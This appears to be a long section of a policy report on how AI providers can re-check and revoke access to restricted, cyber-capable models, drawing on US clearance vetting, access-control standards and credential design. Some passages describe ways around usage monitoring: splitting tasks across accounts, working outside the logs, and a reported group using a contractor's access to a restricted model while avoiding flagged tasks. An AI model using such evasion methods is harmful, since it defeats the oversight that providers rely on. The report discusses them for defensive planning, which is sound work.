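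Each alert also creates work, and during the same quarter the number waiting for DCSA to resolve an issue rose from 9,000 to 27,000. The council attributes the growth in DCSA's total workload to an influx of these cases and a surge in other requests. Agencies scheduled only 73 old reinvestigations, so relabelling those cannot alone explain the increase. The council rated its progress on managing risk as "Poor" that quarter because of delays in improving continuous vetting.

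The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. It classed 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high. DCSA's chart stops at 180,000 alerts per quarter for a far larger group of people, so the two agencies must be counting different things. An AI provider should therefore be wary of using either agency's alert rate to plan its own staffing.

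An open alert can harm the person it concerns. When the March committee met again in September, a contractors' representative said that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new posts. DCSA has also had trouble contacting some of the people who generate alerts. In GAO's survey, an estimated 35% of contractors had at least some difficulty getting information about alert investigations. An employer who cannot find out what an alert concerns cannot correct a mistake or help the employee.

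### Errors in the oversight figures

GAO checked 305 of the statistics that ODNI used to oversee clearances in the spring of 2024. It compared them with individual case records from seven agencies, which together report on more than 90% of clearance holders, and found that 39% were inaccurate and another 24% were incomplete. About half of the inaccurate statistics were off by 50% or more.

The figures for how long clearances took were especially poor, with 36 of 42 inaccurate. Most of those errors arose because DCSA did not follow ODNI's instruction to leave out the slowest 10% of cases and average the rest. From 2020 to 2024, DCSA instead left out the slowest 10% separately for each stage of the process, which made every stage look faster than it was. The results went into public progress reports.

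GAO examined eight kinds of data, including how long agencies take to validate an alert and how long they take to remove access. In seven of the eight, most of the statistics were faulty, so at least one of these two measures had mostly faulty figures. One agency could not produce the case records behind its figure for handling alerts. ODNI officials also said they did not use the data to assess progress, except on the speed of clearances. The public evidence on how long someone keeps access after an alert, the question that matters most here, is therefore weak.

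GAO did not test the estimates of three and seven years or the rate of 1.13 alerts per 100 people. These figures may be right, but they are somewhat uncertain because they come from the same agencies. The latest figures are also somewhat uncertain. The council's two documents for April to June 2026 put DCSA's caseload at 121,000 and at more than 152,000, perhaps because they include different types of case. ODNI has said it will act on GAO's recommendations, but *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reported in July that GAO was still urging it to do so.

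An AI provider could avoid the worst of this by keeping one dated record for each recheck, from the first alert to the final decision, and calculating every average from those records. It should also report the slowest cases, since one of them may well involve a dangerous access holder.

### Why an alert should not revoke access by itself

Even fairly good automated checks can flag mostly harmless people when very few holders are harmful, which is also why debt is a weak warning sign. Suppose a programme has 10,000 holders and five of them turn harmful in a given year. If the checks flag 60% of the harmful holders and 3% of the others, they will flag three harmful holders and about 300 harmless ones.

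| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Harmless | 300 | 9,695 | 9,995 |
| Total | 303 | 9,697 | 10,000 |

Only 3 of the 303 flagged holders, or about 1 in 100, are harmful. The check flags harmful people at 20 times the rate of harmless ones, but there are so many more harmless people that nearly all the flags still fall on them.

In the example, the number of harmful holders and the accuracy of the checks are invented, but the number of alerts is realistic. At a rate of 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people per quarter, 10,000 people would generate about 450 a year. This is more than in the example, although one person can generate several alerts.

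Automatic revocation would take access from 300 harmless holders each year and miss two harmful ones. If each year's false alarms fell at random, about 14% of harmless holders would lose access at least once in five years. For even half of the revocations to be correct, the provider would have to cut the false alarm rate from 3% to 0.03% without missing any more harmful holders.

A second check is a more practical improvement. Suppose a reviewer asks each flagged holder about the alert and confirms their current project with the sponsor. If this clears 95% of the harmless holders but also wrongly clears one of the three harmful ones, 17 people remain, of whom two are harmful. The chance that any one of them is harmful rises from 1% to about 12%, which is enough to justify a closer investigation but not to revoke access permanently. However, the provider now misses three of the five harmful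 holders instead of two.

Suspension is harder to decide on because it may be worthwhile even when the holder is probably innocent. Suppose a two-week suspension costs a harmless holder $10,000 in lost work, while a harmful holder would do $10 million of damage spread evenly over a year, or about $385,000 every two weeks.

After the first alert, with a 1% chance of harm, a suspension would prevent about $3,800 of expected damage and cost about $9,900, so it would not be worth it. After the second check, a suspension would prevent about $45,000 of damage and cost about $8,800, so the provider should suspend access while it investigates.

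The answer changes if a harmful holder could do all $10 million of damage within those two weeks. Suspending after the first alert would then prevent about $99,000 of expected damage, ten times its cost. Such fast damage is more plausible for the top tiers, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to get through the AI Security Institute's hardest range. A provider might reasonably pause upper-tier access on a first alert if it can finish the second check in a day or two. If the check took 13 days, Homeland Security's average, the pause would do much more harm to honest security teams.

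The provider should also set its response separately for each kind of alert, and adjust it using the results of past reviews. A report of a stolen security key nearly always justifies blocking the holder's account at once, but an unpaid medical bill almost never does.

A Pentagon official told the committee in March that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the minutes from NISPPAC (2026). Most of those cases presumably involved new applicants and no alert, so the figure is not a false-alarm rate. But it suggests that trained adjudicators who look at the whole record rarely find enough to refuse someone.

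### What records can and cannot show

An automated check can find only what somebody has entered in a database. It works best for public events such as arrests, bankruptcies and court judgments, and worst for the changes of mind that led several of the insiders discussed earlier to offend.

| Change in the holder | Where the government might see it | What a private provider might see | What usually stays hidden |
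|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Fingerprint and court records | Court records in some countries | Whether it bears on the holder's use of the model |
| Serious debt | Credit reports, bankruptcies, court judgments | A credit report, if the law and the holder permit it | Private loans; whether the holder would take a bribe |
| Foreign travel | Some border records; the traveller's own report | Where the holder signs in from | Whom the holder met and why |
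| Grievance or coercion | Usually nowhere, unless a colleague reports it | Usually nowhere | Nearly everything |
| Misuse of a model | Logs, if the agency runs the system | Requests and answers, if it keeps them | Whether the holder had permission; work done with other tools |

Record checks also lag behind events. Joanne Pike's debts would appear on a credit report only after she had missed payments. If she borrowed from a friend or accepted money from a stranger, the report might never show it.

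Records also contain far more about some people than others. An alert system will detect a court judgment against a poor holder for unpaid rent, but not gambling losses that a rich holder can cover. It will have more data on someone who has lived in one country for 20 years than on someone who arrived last spring. A provider that treated a clean record as proof of reliability would therefore favour people with money and long local histories.

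### What a private provider could copy

Clearance holders work for the government or its contractors, have agreed to intrusive checks, and mostly live under one country's laws. The people an AI provider grants access to may be customers' employees or hobbyists who look for software bugs, spread across dozens of countries. The provider would need a legal basis to check each kind of record in each country, and it cannot use some of the government's tools.

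The FBI generally shares criminal records for employment and licensing only where a federal or state law authorises it. Without such a law for AI access, a provider could not subscribe to the FBI's Rap Back service. It could buy court-record monitoring from an American background-check company, but those services rely largely on names and dates of birth, so they make more mistakes than fingerprint checks do.

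In the United States, an employer can run a credit check on a worker only with the worker's written permission, and it must show the worker the report before using it against them. A provider that does not employ the holder would probably have to rely on the holder's written instructions to the credit agency. Even where credit checks are lawful, they seem excessive for the lowest tier, where the special access adds fairly little.

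European law is stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, a private company may process data about criminal convictions only where EU or national law authorises it. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, which could include automatic revocation if the holder's job depends on the access. Consent may not get a company around these rules, because an employee may not feel free to refuse if their boss wants them on the approved team. In Britain, anyone can request a basic certificate of their own criminal record, but the service for checking later changes covers only more detailed certificates, which the law reserves for certain kinds of work.

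A provider that collected whatever each country allowed would watch an American holder closely and a German one hardly at all. A common minimum would be fairer and easier to run. It could include a yearly declaration by the holder, a duty to report certain events such as a charge for computer crime, and the sponsor's confirmation that it knows of no new concern. Providers can also screen names against public sanctions lists almost anywhere, and many companies already do this for all their customers. Providers would still need local legal advice on the exact form of these checks.

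For the upper tiers, the sponsor is usually better placed than the provider to run any record checks, because it employs the holder, knows the local rules and can discuss an alert in private. The provider could ask only for the date of the latest check and whether the sponsor still supports the access, so it would not need to store anyone's debts or convictions. The 2015 breach is a good reason not to store them, since a file on the personal troubles of people with powerful hacking tools would be very useful to anyone hoping to recruit one of them.

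Independent researchers have no sponsor to do this, so a provider could instead accept a reference from a recognised security organisation or evidence of recent work. Neither would reveal a debt or a grievance, so the provider would have to rely mostly on what it can see in the account.

### Watching how holders use the model

Clearance checks mainly cover a person's life outside the classified system. US agencies monitor activity on classified networks mostly through separate insider-threat programmes. The Teixeira case showed that this monitoring helps little when supervisors see improper searches and fail to act. Much classified work also leaves no central log, because a person can remember a document or talk about it.

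An AI provider is in a much better position because every use of a hosted model passes through its computers. *Usage monitoring*, in which the provider examines requests, answers and account activity for signs of trouble, can therefore serve as a form of re-verification. It lets the provider directly check who controls the account and for what purpose they use it, every day, without asking the holder for anything.

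To recheck a user, a provider would compare current activity with the purpose for which it granted access. If a sponsor obtained access to test its own banking software, requests about that software would fit the stated purpose. If one of the sponsor's users began writing exploits for hospital equipment, the provider could ask the sponsor for the hospital's written permission. An honest tester on a new contract could produce it in an hour. Asking for this permission is a much better second check than asking someone about a debt, because the answer bears directly on whether the use is legitimate.

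Inactivity is informative too. If a holder stops using their access, the provider could switch it off until they ask for it again, which would inconvenience almost nobody.

False alarms remain a problem, partly because monitoring checks people so often. If 10,000 holders each had 200 sessions a year and the monitor wrongly flagged one session in 1,000, reviewers would face 2,000 false alarms a year. That is nearly seven times as many as in the earlier example, even though the false-alarm rate for each check is 30 times lower. Reviewers would do better to look at patterns over several sessions, unless a single request is alarming enough to need an immediate response.

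A careful offender can also keep suspicious work out of the logs. Someone could ask for help with an exploit under the sponsor's normal project and then use the exploit elsewhere, or split a task into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts. They could also commit the crime outside the monitored system, as the ransomware responders did. An absence of suspicious requests is good evidence of how someone uses the model, but much weaker evidence of their reliability.

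Monitoring also depends on the provider keeping enough data, which is a problem with customers that Anthropic exempts from data retention. These customers may have good reasons for secrecy, since their requests can contain details of unpatched flaws. But when the provider can see less, it has more reason to shorten renewal intervals or ask the sponsor for more evidence.

When a record check turns up a debt or an arrest, there is usually time to talk with the holder, and a review lasting a week or two may be quick enough. Misuse of a model, which usage monitoring is meant to catch, may need a response within hours. A provider that can afford only one kind of check should choose usage monitoring and have someone on duty who can suspend an account the same day.

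## When a holder changes role or employer

When Joanne Pike moved from security testing to sales, her provider could see any requests she kept making, but not that she had changed roles. Her employer knew about the move and probably had a standard procedure for it, but the procedure didn't cover the AI workspace.

### How employers handle a move

Large employers manage access through a cycle called *joiner-mover-leaver*. New staff get accounts, people who change jobs get different rights, and people who leave lose theirs. OpenExamPrep's *9.3 Provisioning, Deprovisioning, and Access Reviews* (2026), a study guide, lists two actions for a mover, adding the new access and removing the old. In a well-run company, Pike's transfer would go roughly like this.

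1. The personnel office records her new job and its start date.
2. The identity system, the software that keeps track of every employee's accounts, reads the change and works out which rights a salesperson should have.
3. It removes the rights that only her old job justified.
4. Her new manager, or the owner of the system concerned, approves anything extra that she asks for.
5. Connected services receive the changes and update her accounts.

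The third step is easy to get wrong because the identity system can safely remove only the access it gave Pike under a rule. If an administrator added her to the AI workspace by hand, the system has no record of why she is there and does not remove her. A sponsor can avoid this by linking the workspace to a group that the identity system fills from personnel records. Pike would then lose access to the workspace when she left the testing team.

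Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PS-5 Personnel Transfer* recognises that people who change jobs may still need official records from their previous post. Pike might need two more weeks with the model to finish a report. That is reasonable, but her manager should set an end date at the start, since nobody is likely to remember to do so later. The university applies its procedure only to permanent or long moves, so a short secondment could leave someone with access rights for both posts.

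### What the standard controls require

Many organisations base these procedures on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, publishes the account-management control, AC-2, in *Access Control (AC)*. AC-2 requires an organisation to tell its account managers when someone transfers or no longer needs a system, to review accounts regularly, and to tie account management to its personnel procedures. An enhancement for privileged accounts, which carry unusually powerful rights, requires the organisation to revoke them when the person's role no longer justifies them.

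Control PS-5 in FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* covers transfers. When someone moves to another post, the organisation has to check whether they still need each of their existing access rights, and change any that no longer fit.

NIST leaves each organisation to set the deadlines. Cloudaware's copy of the FedRAMP rules, *PS-5 Personnel Transfer (L)(M)(H)*, gives 24 hours to begin acting on a transfer, and Cloudaware's *AC-2 Account Management (L)(M)(H)* gives eight hours to notify account managers. FedRAMP's own current pages set neither deadline. An AI provider could set the deadline for its sponsors, and one working day seems achievable for an upper-tier team of a few dozen people.

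Who reviews the employee's access also matters. Tarleton State University's *PS-5* assigns the review to the system owner, the employee's former manager "and/or" the new one, so each can easily assume that another has done it. UpGuard's *PS-5*, a security company's guide, recommends that a change in the personnel system automatically create a review task for the new manager and the identity team.

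A holder's former manager should probably revoke the rights left over from the old job, leaving the new manager to approve any new ones. Pike's former manager knows what she used and no longer has a reason to let her keep it. Her new manager, in sales, has never heard of the workspace and may not want to start by taking things away from her.

### How unused rights accumulate

Employees who lack access they need will ask for it, usually the same day, but they don't complain about having access they don't need. If a company acts only on these requests, its employees accumulate access each time they change roles, a problem known as *privilege creep*.

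Suppose a sponsor has 30 testers and six of them move to other departments each year. The sponsor adds their replacements promptly but removes nobody. After three years its workspace lists 48 people, and more than a third of them no longer test anything. Under Anthropic's limit of 75 users for the middle tier, the sponsor would not run out of room for seven and a half years. (The example ignores movers who later leave the company, and assumes that someone closes their logins.)

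People can also accumulate access rights without changing roles. NHI Mgmt Group, an industry body, points out that a long-serving employee may end up with more access than a colleague who changes jobs, because each new request looks reasonable and no transfer prompts a review. A tester who joined one project on industrial equipment might keep access to the critical-systems tier for years after it ends.

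There seems to be no public survey, with a clearly described sample, of how much access people keep after changing role or employer. Companies differ so much that an average might not help a provider. A sponsor can measure this for its own staff in an afternoon by comparing the workspace's user list with the current testing team.

### Why the process stops at the company's edge

PS-5 covers moves between positions "within the organization". Under PS-7, an organisation must require outside firms to report when their staff with credentials or system privileges transfer or leave, and must check that the firms comply.

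A provider could treat each sponsor as an outside firm in this sense, which would go further than the published programme rules.

After Pike's transfer, neither the personnel record of her new job nor her unchanged account with the provider looks wrong by itself. The workspace administrator could compare the two and notice the mismatch, but only if someone mentions the transfer or gives them a reason to look.

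### Four ways to tell the provider

A provider could learn about a change from the holder, the sponsor or the sponsor's software, or by asking for fresh proof. The delays below are rough judgments.

| Method | What the provider learns | Likely delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder must report | The holder has a new job or employer | Days, if the holder remembers | Holders who want to keep the access |
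| Sponsor must report | A named user no longer qualifies | Days or weeks | Changes that never reach the administrator |
| Automatic feed | A user has left the approved group | Minutes to a day | Users added by hand; new work under an old job title |
| Periodic proof of employment | The holder still worked there on a given date | Half the interval, on average | Transfers within the same employer |

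US government personnel must already report certain events themselves. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), issued by ODNI and OPM, the offices that oversee clearances and federal employment, gives them three business days to do so. For people in sensitive posts, these events include an arrest, a debt more than 120 days overdue, and a job offer from a foreign national. An ordinary change of employer is not on the list for prompt reporting, presumably because the old and new employers report it.

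A holder who reports a move may lose a useful tool and gain nothing. Honest people will often report anyway if the provider makes it easy, but the people most worth catching will not. A provider could encourage reporting by promising a quick decision to anyone who reports a move within a few days and requiring a full new application from anyone it catches later. Even then, the duty to report works best as a backup to other checks. A holder who has agreed to it also cannot easily claim to have thought the access would carry over to a new role or employer.

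Defence contractors must report when a cleared employee leaves, according to eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*. They must also report adverse information about cleared employees, but not rumours. That duty continues after the employee leaves, so a contractor cannot avoid reporting misconduct by arranging a quiet resignation.

A sponsor has little reason to hide most moves, because it loses only one user and can add a replacement. It has more reason when reporting a move would threaten the whole grant. For example, a small testing firm without an accreditation needs two certified testers for Anthropic's middle tier. If it has only two and one moves into management, the firm might lose its access by reporting the move honestly.

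The firm could have a strong financial incentive to hide the change. In a hypothetical case, it earns $300,000 a year from work that depends on the grant and needs four months to hire another certified tester. Losing access for that time would cost it $100,000. If the provider has a one-in-ten chance of discovering the concealment, the penalty would have to exceed $1 million for hiding the change to cost more, on average, than reporting it.

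Now suppose the provider gives firms that report promptly four months to find a replacement, under closer monitoring, and this costs the firm only $20,000. The penalty needed falls to $200,000, which is less than the firm would lose from a year without access. A grace period can therefore encourage honest reporting more than a harsher contract would.

Sponsors may also worry that the employee will sue them. The eCFR notes that US courts have protected defence contractors from defamation claims over reports that the government requires. That protection would not automatically cover a report to a private AI company. Sponsors should limit the routine message to facts such as "this user no longer needs access as of 3 June" and leave out the reasons.

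With an **automatic feed**, the sponsor's identity system notifies the provider whenever someone enters or leaves the approved group. The provider doesn't need to see job titles, salaries or disciplinary records. Federal cloud rules are also moving toward automation. In *Identity and Access Management* (2026), FedRAMP expects cloud services to automate how they manage the lifecycle and privileges of all accounts.

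A feed removes most chances to forget, but the sponsor still decides who belongs in the group. An administrator who is tired of complaints might define it as "everyone in security", so that nobody loses access by moving within the department. Administrators may also add manual exceptions after the feed cuts off somebody they need.

Feeds can also fail silently. If the connection breaks, the provider receives no departure notices and may think nobody has left. Sending the full list every day, along with the changes, would make a broken feed obvious.

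**Proof of employment.** The provider could periodically send a code to the holder's work e-mail or ask for a letter from the employer. A code costs almost nothing and would catch many people whose company had closed their mailbox but forgotten their AI account. It would not catch Pike, who moved to sales and still has a company mailbox. Letters have a different weakness, which is that a helpful personnel office will confirm employment without asking what the letter is for.

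The feed is the best main source for upper-tier sponsors, which should have the staff to run it. The former manager's confirmation can cover cases where someone's work changes but their job title doesn't. For a small sponsor, a duty to report and a monthly e-mail code are more realistic.

### How US vetting moves with a person

These methods can tell a provider that someone has moved. The provider then has to decide how much of the old approval still counts.

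In the US vetting system, *transfer of trust* (formerly "reciprocity") means accepting someone the government has already vetted when they move to a new organisation at the same or a lower level. ODNI and OPM apply it to several kinds of move, including when a contractor changes firms while working for the same agency. The new organisation does only the checks the move requires.

Transferring trust can be much faster than running a new background investigation. According to the Performance Accountability Council, decisions to transfer trust within the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) took up to two days from April to June 2026. A new investigation for a high-risk post took about 60 days. The two-day figure covers only one department, so moves between agencies may well take longer.

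*Re-establishment of trust* is for people who return after a break in monitoring. ClearanceJobs' *New Vetting Scenarios Designed to Speed Up On-Boarding* describes the planned rules. After a break of less than three years, the person fills in a new questionnaire and gives fingerprints, but needs no new investigation unless a concern appears. After a break of three to five years, investigators also run selected checks. Under the older practice, anyone away for more than two years had to start again. The government expected its computer systems to support the change by fiscal year 2027, which began in October.

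An AI programme should probably use much shorter periods. After three years away, someone may return to a model far more dangerous than the one they were approved to use. A new role check might be enough after three months away, while a year away might require a new identity check and a full review, though these cut-offs are guesses.

The US system can move people this way because it separates *eligibility*, the judgment that a person is trustworthy enough, from *access*, which depends on the job. The Performance Accountability Council notes that some people who have left the Department of War still appear in its system because they remain eligible. They do not have working access because they no longer have a reason to see secret information.

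### What should follow the person

An AI grant could follow its holder to a new job. This would be convenient for Pike if she joined another testing team, but her new employer would get a restricted capability even though the provider had never assessed that employer. A firm that failed the assessment, or knew it would fail, could get access by hiring an approved tester.

At present, the upper-tier grants stay with the sponsor. This keeps the assessment tied to the right organisation, but it leaves the provider with little information about individuals. A company might remove a tester for misuse, and a few months later another approved company might add the same person to its team. Unless the provider keeps a record of the person as well as the account, the second company could be unaware of the misuse.

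Splitting the grant solves most of both problems. The provider keeps a small personal record that can move with the holder, and the new sponsor supplies the rest.

| Ground | Does it carry over? | What the move requires |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes, if the provider checked it directly | Confirmation that this is the same person, perhaps with a registered hardware key |
| Control of the account | No | A new account under the new sponsor's sign-in rules |
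| Affiliation | No | Confirmation from the new sponsor |
| Role and purpose | No | A named project and tier |
| Reliability | Partly | The new sponsor's own check, and a decision on any open concern |

When a US agency vets someone at a higher level than before, it takes over the main responsibility for that person and must settle any outstanding alerts, according to ODNI and OPM. Without such a rule, a holder could escape an investigation by changing jobs. An AI provider should likewise settle any open concern about a person before giving them access through a new sponsor.

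To create a portable record, the provider would also need to add an identity check for each upper-tier user chosen by an administrator. This would take some effort once but save effort at every later move. The split would also reduce privacy, since the provider would keep a history of where someone had worked. It could limit this by storing the date and result of the identity check and any unresolved concern, and deleting old sponsors' names after a set time.

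### Four awkward moves

A lead tester who becomes head of security leaves hands-on work but stays in the same department, so an identity system that tracks only departments will not flag the change. He may also be the person who approves the user list, and he is unlikely to remove himself.

A holder promoted to manage a team needs to read its findings, which does not require a model that writes exploits. The sponsor should move them to a lower tier and let them ask for the old one back when a project requires it. Someone outside their chain of command should confirm the change. Seniority is a poor reason to leave access in place, as the case of Williams, the Trenchant executive, shows.

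When another company buys the sponsor, every tester may keep the same job and account, so a feed of job changes would not show that the organisation vouching for them has a new owner. Under rules published in the eCFR, US defence contractors must report a change of ownership or control, as well as talks that could reasonably lead to control by a foreign interest. The government therefore learns of those talks before the sale is complete.

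A private provider will find it harder to learn of a sale in advance, because the seller wants to keep the talks secret and the seller's access to the model may be part of what the buyer is paying for. The provider could offer a confidential review before the sale, which would also help an honest buyer. If it learns of the sale only afterwards, it could let the existing team continue for a short time but block new users until it has assessed the new owner. The buyer's other employees should not inherit the access.

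The security clearance system offers little to researchers who work alone, without an employer. *Defense Contractor Layoffs*, a guide for cleared workers who lose their jobs, explains that reinstatement must go through an employer, so in practice these workers need a job offer from a cleared company. Applying the same rule to AI access would shut out bug-bounty hunters.

For these holders, the change to look for is often who pays them. A researcher who used to report flaws to software makers might start selling exploits to a broker without changing address, account or job title. Their requests to the model could look much the same. When a provider asks for a recent bug report at renewal, it could also ask who else receives the researcher's findings. A dishonest researcher could hide the sales, which is one reason to keep individuals on the lowest tier.

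If the researcher later joins an approved company, the personal identity check can move with them. The personal grant should stay separate from the company's, so that each has its own purpose and logs.

**A contractor with two clients.** Suppose a freelance tester works for both a bank and a hospital, and both are approved sponsors. ODNI and OPM have planned for the similar case of a person affiliated with more than one agency. One agency holds the *primary affiliation* and keeps the person enrolled in continuous vetting, while any other agency records an *additional affiliation*. The primary agency must tell the others about alerts and when its own relationship with the person ends. The rules apply in full only once the government's record systems can support them.

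When a tester works for both a bank and a hospital, the provider is better placed than either client to manage the tester's access, because the bank may have no right to know about the hospital. The provider would check the tester's identity once and give them a separate workspace for each client. If the bank ended the tester's contract over suspected misuse, the provider could review the tester's hospital access without telling the hospital where the concern came from. Separate workspaces also make monitoring easier, since requests about the bank's systems would stand out in the hospital workspace's logs.

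### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026, access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most restricted AI models, apparently spread through a contractor. Two weeks after Anthropic announced its release under Project Glasswing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

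Anthropic confirmed much less, saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the company had found no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems. No outcome of the investigation appears to be public.

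The rest comes mainly from one unnamed person and documents Bloomberg viewed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group got in partly through that person's access. The source also said the group had avoided cybersecurity tasks and could reach other unreleased models. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the claim that the group could use Mythos, but they are weaker evidence of when the group started using it, what else it could reach and what it had done.

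If the account is right, the access lasted at least two weeks and may have ended only because someone talked to a journalist. The group's reported restraint was lucky, but it may also have helped the group escape notice, since its requests would have looked ordinary to a monitor checking for cyberattacks.

The contractor's employee had apparently not changed jobs, but other people were using the employee's access. None of the four ways of reporting a move would have triggered a notice, and a better process for handling job changes would not have prevented the misuse. Sign-in credentials tied to the contractor's own devices might have prevented it, as might an environment that could reach only the models needed for the current evaluation.

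The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who have access. David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, said in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. That was an outsider's estimate, but small individual risks do add up across a group that large. If 3,000 people each have a one-in-1,000 chance per year of letting somebody else in, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If the individual chance is ten times smaller, the combined chance is still 26%.

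A provider can reduce that number by giving contractors access one assignment at a time. It would list the individuals at each vendor, the project each is working on, and the date that project ends. Access would end on that date, even if the vendor reported nothing, unless someone at the provider asked for more time.

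## When a holder leaves: how access is withdrawn and how long it takes

An end date works for a contractor on a fixed-term assignment. For most employees, nobody can know the departure date when the provider approves their access, so somebody has to notice the departure, decide which access to withdraw and make the software withdraw it.

### Narrowing, suspension, revocation and exclusion

*Narrowing* limits the holder to a lower tier, fewer models or a single project. It suits a tester who now only reads other people's findings. *Suspension* stops access temporarily, and *revocation* ends it. Either can apply to a whole grant or to one person's place in it. When Joanne Pike resigned, her company had good reason to revoke her access to its workspace, but doing so would not have reflected badly on her. *Exclusion* goes further by barring a person or organisation from applying again.

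A provider needs all four. If it can only ban people permanently, it will hesitate to act on thin evidence, and the holder will keep access in the meantime. A reviewer can suspend someone within minutes on evidence that would never justify a permanent ban, and restore access if the holder successfully contests the decision.

Exclusion is the hardest of the four to enforce because the provider has to recognise the person when they return with a new e-mail address and a new employer, whereas revoking access only requires finding the account. Anthropic's contractor Persona collects and holds identity documents from people who go through Anthropic's check, but a user added by a sponsor's administrator may never have shown one. Someone banned by one company can also still apply to another. The two providers could share a list of excluded people, but a mistake on it would then deny someone access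 at both.

### From notice to the last session

If Pike's company had acted on her resignation, the withdrawal would have gone through five steps.

1. *Notice.* The personnel office tells the workspace administrator, or the provider, that she is leaving.
2. *Decision.* Somebody decides what to withdraw. An ordinary departure leaves nothing to weigh, so software can do this. An allegation of misuse needs a person.
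3. *Change of the grant.* The administrator removes her from the approved group.
4. *Spread.* The change reaches the computers that handle requests.
5. *End of live access.* Her open sessions, keys and running agents stop working.

The third step can be fiddly. In OpenAI's programme, a workspace owner controls access through ChatGPT and the coding app, while an API organisation owner controls access for software. Owning a project is not enough. The two settings are separate, so removing Pike from the workspace would not affect an API key she had copied. If she had the special access both directly and through a group, removing her from the group would leave the direct assignment in place. Some customers also reach the same models through Amazon's cloud. If a sponsor has only one owner, nobody can make the change when that owner is on holiday or is the person leaving.

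An OpenAI key belongs to a project rather than a person. The sponsor could switch off special access for the whole project, but that would also stop colleagues' software. It would normally be better to cancel the key Pike knew and give the remaining programs a new one.

The fourth step is quick. OpenAI tells customers to allow about 10 minutes for workspace changes and up to about 15 for API projects. It gives these times in instructions for setting up and correcting access, but switching access off presumably takes about as long.

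Agents complicate the last step because they can keep working long after the person who started them has gone home. If a provider checked permission only when a job began, a tester could start a 15-hour job, about the length of a typical Zero Energy run, at 5 p.m. on their last day and have the result by 8 the next morning. The provider can prevent this fairly easily, because each step the agent takes needs another response from the provider's computers. The provider can check the grant before each response and refuse to send it if the grant has been withdrawn.

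Stopping the agent may leave a mess, however, such as a back door or test accounts in a client's network if it was halfway through an authorised penetration test. For an ordinary departure, a colleague should take over the job and either finish it or clean up. If the provider suspects an attack in progress, it should stop the agent immediately and leave the cleanup until afterwards.

### Keys, tokens and signals

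How long live access survives depends mostly on what the user or program presents to prove that it may use the model.

A **static key** works until someone deletes it from the provider's list of valid keys. The provider checks each key against this list, so a deleted key stops working as soon as the deletion spreads through the provider's systems. The problem is that people forget to delete keys.

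A **short-lived token** contains its own expiry time. The login system signs the token, and the AI service can accept it by checking the signature and the time, without checking with the login system that the person still works there. This is fast, but someone who loses their job one minute after receiving a one-hour token may keep access for another 59 minutes. The login system must also stop issuing new tokens to that person. Many systems use a longer-lived credential, called a refresh token, to obtain new tokens without another sign-in, and if an administrator forgets to cancel it, the person can keep renewing their access.

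**Workload identity federation** gives programs short-lived credentials. Suppose Pike's company runs a scanner every night on a cloud server. The cloud's identity system gives the scanner a signed statement identifying it. The scanner sends this statement to the AI provider, which already trusts that identity system and returns a token that soon expires. The scanner doesn't need a permanent key stored in a file, so a departing employee has no such key to copy.

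The token belongs to the scanner, though, and the company wants the scanner to keep running after Pike resigns. If she can still edit its code, she could have it send requests for her, so the company must also remove her access to the server and the code repository.

Two standards from the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that writes rules for online login, address the period when a token still works after access should have ended. The **Shared Signals Framework** describes how one system sends another signed security messages about a user they share. The **Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP)** defines messages for specific events, such as a session ending, a credential changing or a device no longer meeting the company's security rules. The foundation approved final versions of both in September 2025.

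With these in place, the sponsor's login system could report the end of Pike's session as soon as the personnel office closed her record, and the provider could stop accepting her token before it expired. This depends on somebody closing the record and on both sides supporting the standards, and the provider still chooses what to do with each message. OpenAI's onboarding guide does not mention these signals.

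### Adding up the delays

Exposure time after a departure is the sum of four delays:

exposure time = notice + decision + spread + remaining life of the credential

Suppose a sponsor reports a departure two days late, the provider spends a day reviewing it, and the holder's API key then stays valid for another seven days. If nobody cancels the key, the exposure time is about ten days. With one-hour tokens it falls to about three days, two of which come from the sponsor's late notice. Shortening the tokens from an hour to ten minutes would save 50 minutes out of roughly 73 hours.

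| Arrangement | Notice | Review before access stops | Spread | Credential | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day key that nobody cancels | 2 days | 1 day | 15 minutes | 7 days | About 10 days |
| One-hour token | 2 days | 1 day | 15 minutes | 1 hour | About 3 days |
| One-hour token, suspension during the review | 2 days | None | 15 minutes | 1 hour | About 2 days |
| One-hour token, automatic notice | 15 minutes | None | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |

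Ten days is close to the worst case for a key that the sponsor replaces weekly, and the average would be about six and a half. If the provider deleted the key as soon as it reached a decision, a static key would end access slightly sooner than the one-hour token. Short-lived credentials therefore mainly protect against someone forgetting to delete a key, which happens often enough to justify using them.

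The last row shows how much advance notice can reduce exposure time. Most people who resign give several weeks' notice, so the sponsor could schedule the removal of access for the end of their last day and bring exposure time close to zero. The sponsor might narrow access sooner if the person has no more testing to do.

When an employer dismisses someone, it chooses the moment, so it knows in advance when access should end. But the employee may become angry just when that access is supposed to stop.

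### The Akhter brothers

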